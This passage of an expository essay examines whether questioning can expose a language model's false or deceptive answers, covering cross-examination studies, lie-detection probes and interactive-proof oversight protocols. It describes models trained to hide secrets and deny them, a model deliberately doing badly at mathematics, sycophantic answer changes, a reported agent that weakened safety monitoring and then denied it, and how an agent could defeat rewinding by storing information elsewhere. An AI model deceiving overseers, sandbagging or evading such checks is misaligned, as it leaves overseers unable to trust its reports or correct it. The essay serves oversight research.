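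A large penalty can therefore make up for a low rate of detection, but only if the judge seldom rules against true answers. If the judge rules against true answers as often as false ones, both earn the same reward on average, and no value of *L* makes the truth more rewarding. With the children who played computer games, a judge who treated every retraction as proof of a lie would have ruled against true answers about as often as false ones. Penalizing a model on that basis would train it never to retract anything. To avoid this, the developer needs a way to identify false answers that does not depend on how the model behaves under questioning.

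## Do a language model's wrong answers come apart under questioning?

A false answer conflicts with at least some true answers, so a respondent who gives a false answer and then answers enough related questions correctly will end up contradicting it. Socrates and the cross-examining lawyer both rely on this, and it gives a weaker questioner some hope of catching a language model's mistakes without knowing the right answers. The method works only if the model answers the related questions correctly and the questioner finds the ones whose answers conflict with the mistake. Researchers can measure how often this happens by questioning a model about thousands of claims they already know to be true or false.

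### One model cross-examines another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model question another. In their example, the examined model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, and whether Hera has anything to do with marriage. The model now answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus and then rejects the original claim.

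In each examination, the examiner read the claim and wrote its first questions. It then read the answers and decided whether to ask more, for up to five rounds. Finally, it declared the claim correct or incorrect, and any unclear verdict counted as a rejection. A typical examination had six or seven questions. In most of the experiments, the examiner and the respondent were the same model with different instructions, so the examiner knew no more than the respondent.

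The researchers took 1,000 factual questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the results when GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, examined each of its own claims three times and rejected those that failed at least twice. The last column shows how many false claims the model withdrew when the researchers simply asked whether it was sure.

| Question set | Claims that were true | False claims caught | Rejected claims that were really false | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" |
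|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 35.7% |

These are good results for a questioner with no outside information. Of 1,000 TriviaQA claims, about 228 were false. The examination caught about 184 of them and wrongly rejected about 34 of the 772 true ones. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only about 41 of the false claims.

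It is less clear that long questioning was responsible. Cohen and colleagues report that, on Natural Questions, a combined accuracy score for an older model, GPT-3, fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without the follow-up rounds. But the 78.0 comes from a vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Repeating the examination may therefore have helped more than prolonging it.

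When the examination failed, the respondent had usually given the examiner other wrong answers. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it has six. The examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, and the respondent repeated that it has eight, adding that three edges meet at each. Both statements are true of a cube. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the respondent has learned a large set of false claims that agree with each other.

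Even so, a better question could have exposed the octahedron error. If three edges meet at each of eight vertices, there are twelve edges, because every edge joins two vertices. An octahedron has eight faces. For a solid of this kind, Euler's formula requires that the vertices minus the edges plus the faces equal 2, but 8 − 12 + 8 is 4. The formula was very probably in the model's training data, but the examiner would have had to know that it was relevant, just as Socrates had to know about the diagonal.

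### How much a contradiction is worth

Suppose that true answers stay consistent under questioning 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, and that a judge starts out 50% sure that an answer is true. Of 100 such answers, 50 are true, of which 45 stay consistent, and 50 are false, of which 30 stay consistent. So 45 of the 75 consistent answers are true, and consistency raises the judge's confidence only from 50% to 60%. Of the 25 inconsistent answers, 5 are true, so inconsistency lowers the judge's confidence to 20%.

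The judge therefore learns much more from a contradiction than from consistency. But a contradiction is weaker evidence against a respondent who is usually right. If 90 of the 100 answers are true, 9 true answers and 4 false ones lead to a contradiction, so an answer that leads to one is still 69% likely to be true.

More rounds of questions help only if later rounds catch wrong answers that earlier rounds missed. If the rounds were independent, an answer that stayed consistent through five of them would be 88% likely to be true, up from 50% before questioning. If every answer that passes the first round also passes the rest, the probability is still only 60% after the fifth.

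Models sometimes contradict their own correct answers because they make mistakes in what they say next. *Hallucination-R1*, a 2026 paper on paraphrased questions, focuses on cases where a model answers a question correctly and then gets a rewording of it wrong. A judge who sees both answers and trusts the later one will be misled. A model can also be right about a claim and wrong about the facts that support it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates and answered a separate question about each. When one version of DeepSeek chose correctly, it got both supporting questions right only 62% of the time. A questioner who checked its reasons would have found fault with many correct choices.

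In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for conflicts within a model's explanation of its answer. Their program breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. It picks out statements that bear on the answer, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and pairs each question with the reply a consistent model should give.

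In one case, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and the model is asked who is giving. The model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then chose the Sikh guest. One of the program's follow-up questions is whether donating items is giving. To be consistent with its choice, the model would have to answer no, which is hard to believe and conflicts with its own explanation.

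Human evaluators gave full marks to a question if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected reply. The best version of the program earned full marks in 18 of 40 attempts, and the best language model working alone earned them in 23 of 60. The program produced nothing usable in 12 of its attempts, but software can easily discard those. Among the questions that remained, 64% of the program's earned full marks, compared with 41% of the language model's. However, Villa and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers the questions exposed.

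### Errors that survive every question

The calculation assumed that 60% of false answers stay consistent, but the true figure depends on the model and the subject, and some errors are very stable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's first answer to each question with fifteen more, and classed an error as stable if all fifteen had the same meaning as the first. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining mistakes may increasingly be ones that repeated questioning does not reveal.

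Tan and colleagues tested the semantic-entropy method described earlier, which flags answers that vary. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable errors, which is roughly no better than guessing.

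Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar result on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Participants in a graduate computing course collected fifty answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. Some questions may have had a wrong answer marked as correct, which would inflate both numbers.

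Ding also shuffled the order of the answer options. GPT-4.1 favoured the same option in every ordering, whatever its letter, for only 56% of the questions. A model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated can therefore still change it when the question is presented differently.

Rewording the question can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, many versions of each question. The models answered at least one version correctly for 62% of the questions they had originally got wrong, and gave a confident wrong answer to every version for 36%. When the researchers told the models they could reply "I don't know", the share with only confident wrong answers fell to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty at least once on most of the others.

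This is encouraging for a weaker questioner, who needs no knowledge of the subject to give a model permission to admit ignorance. But Kim and colleagues applied these categories only to questions that the model had got wrong at first, so their figures do not show how often the same permission leads a model to express doubt about a right answer. Detectors based on uncertainty also missed half of the few errors that remained.

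### Right answers given up

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when it would otherwise have answered differently. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) produced it by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions. In that sentence, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. The model often agreed.

Misleading hints can change newer models' answers too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint in the form of an answer key that gave a different answer. With up to sixteen attempts per question, they collected between 197 and 601 questions per model on which it sometimes followed the hint and sometimes kept its original answer. The results show that a model can abandon an answer it always gave without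 the hint, but they don't measure how often this happens, because the questions were selected for changed answers.

Sycophancy can make a contradiction useless as evidence. Suppose that a questioner's doubts reduce the share of true answers that stay consistent from 90% to 60%, the same share as for false answers. Of 100 answers, half of them true, 30 true and 30 false ones now stay consistent, and 20 of each are contradicted. A judge who thought an answer was 50% likely to be true should still think so, whether or not the model contradicts it. The same thing happened with the child witnesses who gave up correct answers as readily as wrong ones.

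Not every challenge has this effect. When Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "Are you sure?" about its TriviaQA claims, it withdrew about 41 of 228 false ones and only about 10 of 772 true ones. That question suggests no alternative answer, whereas the challenges in the other two experiments included one, which the models often accepted. A questioner is therefore safest asking about related facts without revealing which answer she suspects or hopes for.

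### Lies that hold together

A respondent who knows the truth and wants to hide it can plan answers that do not conflict. Pacchiardi and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model gave the right answer under ordinary instructions. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?", and it stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-up exchanges. In one example, they had shown the model how to reason privately about telling a lie, but not about defending one. When they asked whether its answer was accurate, it reasoned that it should defend the lie and said yes.

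They therefore asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, all unrelated to its subject, instead of looking for contradictions. Of these, 24 were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Another 10 were simple factual questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 had no clear right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The researchers returned the conversation to the same point before each question so that one reply could not affect the next. They then used a simple statistical model to find which patterns of replies tended to follow a lie.

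The questioner can use this method without knowing the disputed subject. The method separated GPT-3.5's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, even on new topics. In role-played scenes where the model had a reason to lie, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, the AUC was 0.76. On sycophantic answers it was 0.42, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, although a version that also used the probabilities of the replies reached 0.74. The researchers could not fully explain why the method worked on so many kinds of lie, which makes it hard to predict where it will fail.

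This approach failed badly in a harder test by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tried a version of it on 31 open models instructed to lie, then on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One was convinced that the user was a woman. When a user asked whether it believed this, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it did know and should deny it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

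The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. For the unrelated questions, the median was 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.50, no better than chance, on the trained models. Training was not the only cause, because the method also did poorly when the researchers produced the gender secret with instructions alone. This sort of lie also differs from a wrong answer to a trivia question.

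Another language model that read the private reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected their training examples so that the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning, which gave this judge an advantage. A user who sees only the final replies also could not use this method.

Yet the trained models contradict themselves when asked the right questions. The model that denied knowing the user's gender also translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form of the verb. Cooney and colleagues trained another model to do badly at mathematics in English but normally in every other language. A questioner who gave it the same problem in English and French might notice the difference. These questions work because the model uses the hidden information for another task, whereas a direct question prompts the denial it has learned.

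The French translation is close to a successful elenchus, but it depended on what the researchers already knew. They had planted the secret, so they knew to choose a sentence whose French form depends on the speaker's gender. An overseer who did not suspect that the secret involved gender would have had no reason to look at the verb. These models were not trained against such tests, and a model with more practice at hiding might learn to use the masculine form.

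### Reading the model instead of the reply

Other researchers use follow-up questions to produce a signal inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors called probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations. The probes use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it has just stated something it believes to be false. The researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the model's reply themselves, first as "Yes" and then as "No". Their evidence is the difference between the probe's readings for the two replies, not the replies themselves.

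In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was telling the truth. The researchers removed the models' private reasoning so that the conversations had the same structure. A probe told the models apart with an AUC of 0.995, even though the visible words gave readers no clue to which one was lying.

The probes did well on most of the other models with hidden goals, including several that Cooney and colleagues had built. The AUC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The probes were trained on a larger and more varied dataset than earlier probes, which may be why they succeeded where Cooney and colleagues' probes had mostly failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials that a monitor had classified clearly by reading the private reasoning,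 so ambiguous cases may be harder.

A simpler method worked about as well as the most elaborate probe. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned, before replying, to admitting and denying a falsehood. This comparison had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. So a model that always answers "Yes, I was truthful" can assign that answer a slightly lower probability when it is lying, which a person who sees only the answer would miss.

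Adding a question does not always help such detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the question "Did you respond truthfully?" greatly improved detection for Llama models on one set of examples and made no difference on another. For Qwen models, it made detection slightly or moderately worse.

Better detection is also needed outside experiments. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

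### What a sincere answer would be

Socrates insisted that people say what they believed. A questioner who applies this rule to a language model has to know whether the model has a belief on the matter, and even the researchers who trained it are often unsure.

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue and be lying, it might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned to give that answer without believing anything about the sky's color. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model may be working correctly, because the model may not be lying.

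Any test of whether questioning exposes a model's lies is partly circular, because showing that a model is lying means showing that it believes something else, which already requires some way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues used the models' private reasoning and their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks as evidence of what the models believed. Their tests therefore cover only models whose lies show up in one of these places, and the lies of the most dangerous models might not.

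Role-play also makes it hard to say whether a model is lying. A model that normally says the Moon landing was real will say it was staged if told to play a conspiracy theorist. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count this as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. They argue that the user hears the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. But one could equally say that the character is speaking, not the assistant, and that the character is sincere.

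They tested eight existing probes on models playing fifteen such characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the character's instructions. Further tests suggested that some failed because they were responding to whether an answer was likely in that context or whether it followed instructions, both of which usually go along with truth in the probes' training examples.

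Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar problem in a model they had built. When its instructions described the user as a business customer, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. With free users it behaved normally. At a setting that wrongly flagged 2% of honest statements, their probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. They suggest the model in its free-user role may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. Someone who questioned it in that role could get a sincere denial and learn nothing about how it treats business customers.

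### Knowledge that the answers leave out

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, describes a deeper version of this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the security cameras will show after any action it takes, and to do this well it has presumably learned a good deal about what happens in the room. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the AI may have the information that the diamond is gone, while a human watching the screen still sees it there.

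The developers want the AI to tell them what it knows, so they train a part of it, called the reporter, to answer questions. They can correct its answers only when they know the truth themselves. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training: one that translates what the AI knows into words, and one that says what a human would believe after watching the screen. Their answers differ only when the human would be wrong, and the developers cannot supply the right answer in those cases.

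A questioner using the elenchus could not tell these reporters apart. The second one says that the diamond is safe, that nobody has entered the room, and that the camera is working. All of its answers fit the same false picture, and they also fit everything the human can check. It can work out each answer from what the questioner would expect, so it does not have to remember a story or resist pressure as a human liar does. Its answers would contradict each other only if the questioner's own beliefs about the room did.

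Nobody has yet found a general solution. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other checks, from a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes. In June 2026 they judged that current methods were far from achieving the strong hope.

The results that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October are the best evidence so far that probing may come closer to solving the Alignment Research Center's problem. They trained their probes mainly on falsehoods that anyone could identify by reading the conversation, and the probes then detected many that nobody could identify that way, which is the kind of step the problem requires. But the researchers could score the probes only because they already knew what each model was hiding, or could find out by asking it in a neutral setting. In the vault example,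 the developers would have no such answer to check the probe against. The man with asthma could not use a probe at all, because he sees only the chatbot's words.

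## When can questions to one untrusted respondent prove an answer?

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed questions that expose a false claim using only the respondent's answers, however capable the respondent is and however carefully it has planned its lies. These questions work only for claims with the right mathematical structure. Researchers have recently studied whether similar questions can work when the answer also depends on human judgement, as medical advice does.

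### A test that a liar passes only by luck

In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A respondent can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the relabelling, which anyone can check. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because two graphs with 20 dots each have about 2.4 quintillion possible relabellings, too many for a weak questioner to rule out one by one.

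Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove an answer by questioning an untrusted respondent. Computer scientists call the questioner the verifier and the respondent the prover. Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are different.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
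3. The prover says which graph it was.
4. The verifier compares this with the coin toss and rejects the claim if the prover is wrong.

For example, A might be a ring of six dots and B two separate triangles. Every dot has two lines in both graphs, but a prover who follows the lines can always tell a shuffled ring from shuffled triangles. If A and B are isomorphic, the prover can't tell a shuffled copy of one from a shuffled copy of the other and can only guess, so a false claim passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1024.

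In an interactive proof, a verifier questions an untrusted prover, and the exchange has two guarantees. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol will always or nearly always convince the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no strategy lets a prover convince the verifier, except with a small probability.

A judge who starts out 50% sure that the graphs differ should be 99.9% sure after ten right answers. In the earlier example of a model under questioning, a consistent answer raised the same judge's confidence only to 60%.

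The graph test is also a counterexample to the argument in the *Charmides* that only a doctor can recognise a doctor. The verifier cannot tell the graphs apart but can test someone who claims to be able to. In the same way, a person who tastes no difference between two wines can test a wine taster by pouring them in a secret order.

### How one lie forces another

The graph test suits one problem. A more general technique turns a claim into arithmetic, so that a prover who makes a false claim has to keep making false claims until the verifier can check one.

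The statement "x or y", where x and y are each 1 for true or 0 for false, is true in three of the four possible cases. It can be written in arithmetic as x + y − xy, which equals 1 in those three cases and 0 when x and y are both 0. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the four values add up to 4.

The verifier asks for a formula that gives the subtotal for each value of x. The true formula is x + 1, which gives subtotals of 1 and 2 and a total of 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to offer a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3. The two formulas describe different straight lines, so they agree for at most one value of x.

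The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 17. The true subtotal is 18, but the prover's formula gives 35, so the prover has to defend another false number. The verifier asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 17, then picks a random number for y as well. It can now work out x + y − xy itself and compare the result with the value from the prover's formula. (To keep the numbers small, both sides use only remainders after division by 101.) The prover avoids being caught only if a random number happens to be one where a false formula and the true one give the same value. The chance of that is less than 2% over the two rounds.

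Checking the four cases directly would be quicker. But a statement with 60 letters has more than a quintillion cases, and this method needs only 60 rounds. Longer statements produce curves instead of straight lines, so the verifier has to choose its random numbers from a larger range.

In a theorem published in 1992, Adi Shamir extended the technique to show that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). IP is the class of problems whose answers a single prover can prove to a weak verifier by interaction. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE problems include working out whether the first player can force a win in many board games. The theorem puts no limit on how hard the honest prover has to work, so researchers have since looked for "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover's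 task is feasible too.

Protagoras could see where Socrates' questions were leading and avoid the trap, but a prover cannot prepare for a number that the verifier picks at random during the exchange. Socrates also needed the respondent to agree to every premise, while the verifier can check the final answer itself, using a coin toss it remembers or a sum it can do.

How well questioning works also depends on the subject. A prover who claims a false total must also give a false line, which is wrong at almost every point, so almost any random question will expose it. A doctor can be wrong about the dose of one drug and right about everything else, so very few questions will reveal the mistake.

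### When the answer depends on human judgement

The verifier in the arithmetic example could calculate the value of "x or y" when x was 17. It could not do the same for a medical judgement, such as whether a patient with a wheeze and no fever needs to go to hospital. A doctor can answer that question when the wheeze is either present or absent, but the question has no meaning when the wheeze has the value 17.

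Computer scientists would call the doctor an oracle, a source of answers that people can consult but whose workings they cannot inspect. A database that people can only search is another oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is correct depends on human judgement, and having a person read the whole contract closely would be very expensive for one piece of training feedback.

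A result about interactive proofs "relativises" if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls results of this type "famously nonrelativizing". It cites Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser, who constructed an oracle for which a single prover cannot prove even some claims that something does not exist. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) notes that this failure also occurs with a random oracle, whose answers are like independent coin tosses.

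Chen and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is reasonable for tasks that depend on human judgement throughout, but too strict for ordinary computation, where the classical results still apply. For example, Noga Amit and colleagues have proposed "self-proving" models, which learn to give an interactive proof along with each answer.

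*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover protocol can substantially reduce the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle across all computations. The proof compares two nearly identical oracles.

Suppose an expert would answer yes or no about each of 100,000 records, and a prover states whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A dishonest prover picks one record at random, pretends the expert would give the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest prover. Its claim is false because changing one answer switches the count between odd and even.

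If the verifier asks the expert about 1,000 records, it has a 1% chance of asking about the altered one. Otherwise, it sees what it would have seen if the expert had given the opposite answer and the claim had been true. Completeness requires the verifier to accept the claim when it is true, so it also accepts the claim when it is false. Further questions to the prover do not help, because the prover can answer each one as if the altered record were real.

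Barbara and colleagues show that this difficulty remains however many rounds of questions the verifier asks, even if the dishonest prover has limited computing power. However, their theorem concerns a random oracle, and human judgement is not random. An expert who says yes about one record will probably say yes about a near copy of it. Many useful conclusions also do not depend on every answer. The theorem therefore does not rule out protocols that work in more favourable cases. Debate avoids the difficulty by adding a second prover and assuming that one of the two is honest.

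### Checking a sample of the answers

To avoid relying on an honest second prover, Chen and colleagues first consider robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Computing whether a count is odd or even is not robust, because a single wrong answer changes the result. A majority vote that splits 70 to 30 is much more robust, because a fifth of the votes would have to change to alter the result.

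If the result is robust, the verifier needs to check only a sample of the answers. If the prover claims the wrong result for that vote, at least a fifth of the answers behind its claim must be false. Each random check with the oracle then has at least a one-in-five chance of finding a false answer, so the chance that 21 checks find none is less than 1%. The verifier needs the same number of checks for a thousand votes as for a billion. It needs more if the result is less robust, with 44 checks if a wrong result requires 10% of the answers to be false and 459 if it requires only 1%.

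The sample is useless if the prover can decide on its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. It could use false answers to reach its result and then give true ones when asked. Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover commit to all its answers first. In one version, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and commits to a list of every question to the oracle and every answer.
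2. It proves that the answers on the list lead to the claimed output. With the answers filled in, this is an ordinary computation with no oracle, so existing proof methods can handle it.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, shows that they were on the original list, and the verifier checks each answer with the oracle.

The prover makes the commitment with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Finding two different pieces of data with the same code should be infeasible. The prover computes a code for each entry, combines the codes in pairs until only one is left, and sends that one to the verifier. To reveal an entry later, the prover also sends the few intermediate codes that connect the entry to the final one. If the prover had changed the entry, the codes would no longer match.

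Another version uses checksums, which are summaries of a list. Two different lists cannot have the same checksum if both are close enough to the correct list. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But the more wrong answers a computation can tolerate, the longer the checksums have to be. The verifier can shorten them by assuming the computation tolerates fewer wrong answers than it does, but then it has to check more answers with the oracle.

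Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for computations that need not be robust. It works when the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose graph is a fairly simple curve. If the prover's answers follow a different curve, the two can cross at only a few points, so one random check will almost certainly expose the difference. The same reasoning applied to the straight lines in "x or y". The table shows how much work is required, leaving out smaller factors. In the table, *d* is the number of stages in a computation whose later questions depend on earlier answers.

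| Type of commitment | What has to be true | Answers checked with the oracle | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | The computation is robust | Proportional to *d*/ε | Grows with *d* and with the longest chain of steps |
| Hash codes | The computation is robust, and the prover cannot break the hash function | Proportional to 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Committed polynomials | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the prover cannot break the cryptography | One | Grows very slowly with the size of the problem |

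One check takes very little work, but the oracle must answer at a random point on the curve, which usually doesn't correspond to an ordinary question. A database can do this after a standard conversion into a polynomial. A doctor cannot, because she has no way to judge inputs such as a wheeze with the value 17. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

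Robustness is the more promising condition for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

Having several people make each judgement helps with occasional human mistakes, but it may not provide the robustness that sampling needs. Suppose the question is whether any of 10,000 clauses makes a contract void, and five people judge each clause. If exactly one clause does, a prover can hide it by falsifying three of the five judgements about it, which is 0.006% of all 50,000 judgements. A sample would almost certainly miss them. Asking more people about every clause would not help, because the prover would still have to falsify only about the same fraction of the judgements. Chen and colleagues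 list as an open problem a theory of when redundancy makes a task robust.

The honest prover also needs every answer that the computation uses, not just the sampled ones. It can look up answers that are in a database, but it can't get a lawyer to judge 50,000 clauses. In practice, an AI would have to predict most of the judgements, and an honest AI that predicted them badly would fail the checks.

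### An AI that cannot remember the last question

A hash function is secure only until someone finds a way to break it, and the prover here may be a very capable AI. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI has recently challenged cryptographic assumptions. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-trusted conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Other researchers then used those results to derive a faster algorithm for a problem that much of today's encryption depends on.

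Guan and colleagues can get a commitment from the prover without cryptography because the prover is a program the verifier controls. The verifier can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The AI then answers the second question with no memory of the first. Pacchiardi and colleagues used the same method in their lie-detection experiments.

Once the verifier saves the AI's state, the AI's reply to every possible question is fixed, as long as the saved state includes any random numbers the AI will use. The replies are like a written list that the AI can no longer change, and the verifier can read a few entries without the AI sending the whole list.

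Suppose the AI has used a false "yes" for judgement 4,012 to reach its result. If the verifier asks about that judgement and the AI says "yes", checking with the oracle will expose the false answer. In an ordinary conversation, the AI could say "no" and adjust its later answers to fit, but after a rewind it can't, because it does not know what it said before. It could plan from the start to say "no", but then its list would no longer lead to the claimed result. The protocol encodes the list with an error-correcting code, so changing one entry changes a large part of the encoding. A few random questions are therefore enough to reveal, with high probability, that the list and the result do not match.

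The number of oracle checks is proportional to 1/ε. If the output can withstand 10% wrong answers, one run needs 18 checks and accepts a false result at most one time in three. The verifier can restore the AI to its starting state and repeat the run with new random questions. After ten runs, the chance of accepting a false result is below 1 in 59,000.

Guan and colleagues tested the efficiency of their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that tried to identify a digit from six of its pixels and was correct 59.4% of the time. The computation queried the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it labeled most of them as a particular digit. The largest version used 2²⁶ views, about 67 million.

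The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries across sizes, and 80 for the largest, which is 840,000 times fewer than the full computation. Its chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. Generating the proof took the prover about 60 times as long as doing the computation. The verifier ran faster than the computation only above roughly seven million views. Each query in this test was a quick table lookup, but the number of queries would matter far more if each one took a minute of an expert's time.

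This experiment measured the resources the protocol requires. The reported runs used honest provers, so they did not measure how often it catches liars. The low chance of accepting a false result comes from the mathematical proof. Guan and colleagues also chose images for which the majority was fairly clear, and they acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated these majorities by sampling about as many views without a prover. The protocol is needed for more complicated computations, such as those in which later questions depend on earlier answers, but they have not tested it on these.

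Rewinding fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier does not reset. An AI agent that can write files or send messages could record the first question and look it up before answering the second. To prevent this, the verifier would have to cut off or restore everything the agent can reach, which is feasible when a developer tests a model in isolation but much harder when an agent works on the open internet. A chatbot user can roughly rewind the AI by editing an earlier message, but cannot be sure that the company's software has kept no record of the original.

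Human witnesses can't be reset in this way, so in this respect an AI is easier to question. Euthyphro remembered what he had already granted, and a witness who expects a hostile lawyer can rehearse a story and keep later answers consistent with it.

### Answers with a signature

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids the need for robustness by having the oracle sign its answers. In one example, an AI uses an employee's medical records to conclude that the employee is fit to work at heights. The conclusion depends on a physician's answers to several medical questions. The physician attaches to each answer a digital signature that anyone can check but nobody else can produce. The AI then proves that answers with valid signatures lead to its conclusion.

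The verifier does not have to repeat any question to the physician. The method works even for computations like the odd-or-even count, because the prover cannot change an answer without forging a signature. A signed answer, like the hospital's computer record of when someone opened the scan, comes from a source other than the witness.

The signer must be trustworthy and keep the signing key secret. Every answer the computation uses needs a signature, so the physician must give all of them. The method saves the verifier's time but not the physician's.

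Chiesa and colleagues focus mainly on privacy, which signatures also help protect. They prove that without signatures, a verifier cannot always check a result while the underlying data stays secret, even if the verifier can do as much work as the full computation. For example, a drug company might claim that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. A buyer who wants to repeat the test has to know what the molecule is to send it to the laboratory. With signed results, the company can prove that the molecule passed without revealing it.

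### The verifier must know what to check

All these protocols prove that a particular computation gives a particular output. The verifier may be too weak to run the computation but must have a description of it. Chen and colleagues call the case without a description an open problem, and say it would cover training an AI on tasks that people do not know how to do themselves.

A description of the AI model would not be enough to prove that its answer is right. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing methods for proving that a language model produced a certain output from a certain input. For the man with asthma, such a proof would show that the chatbot told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which he already knew, but not whether the advice is right.

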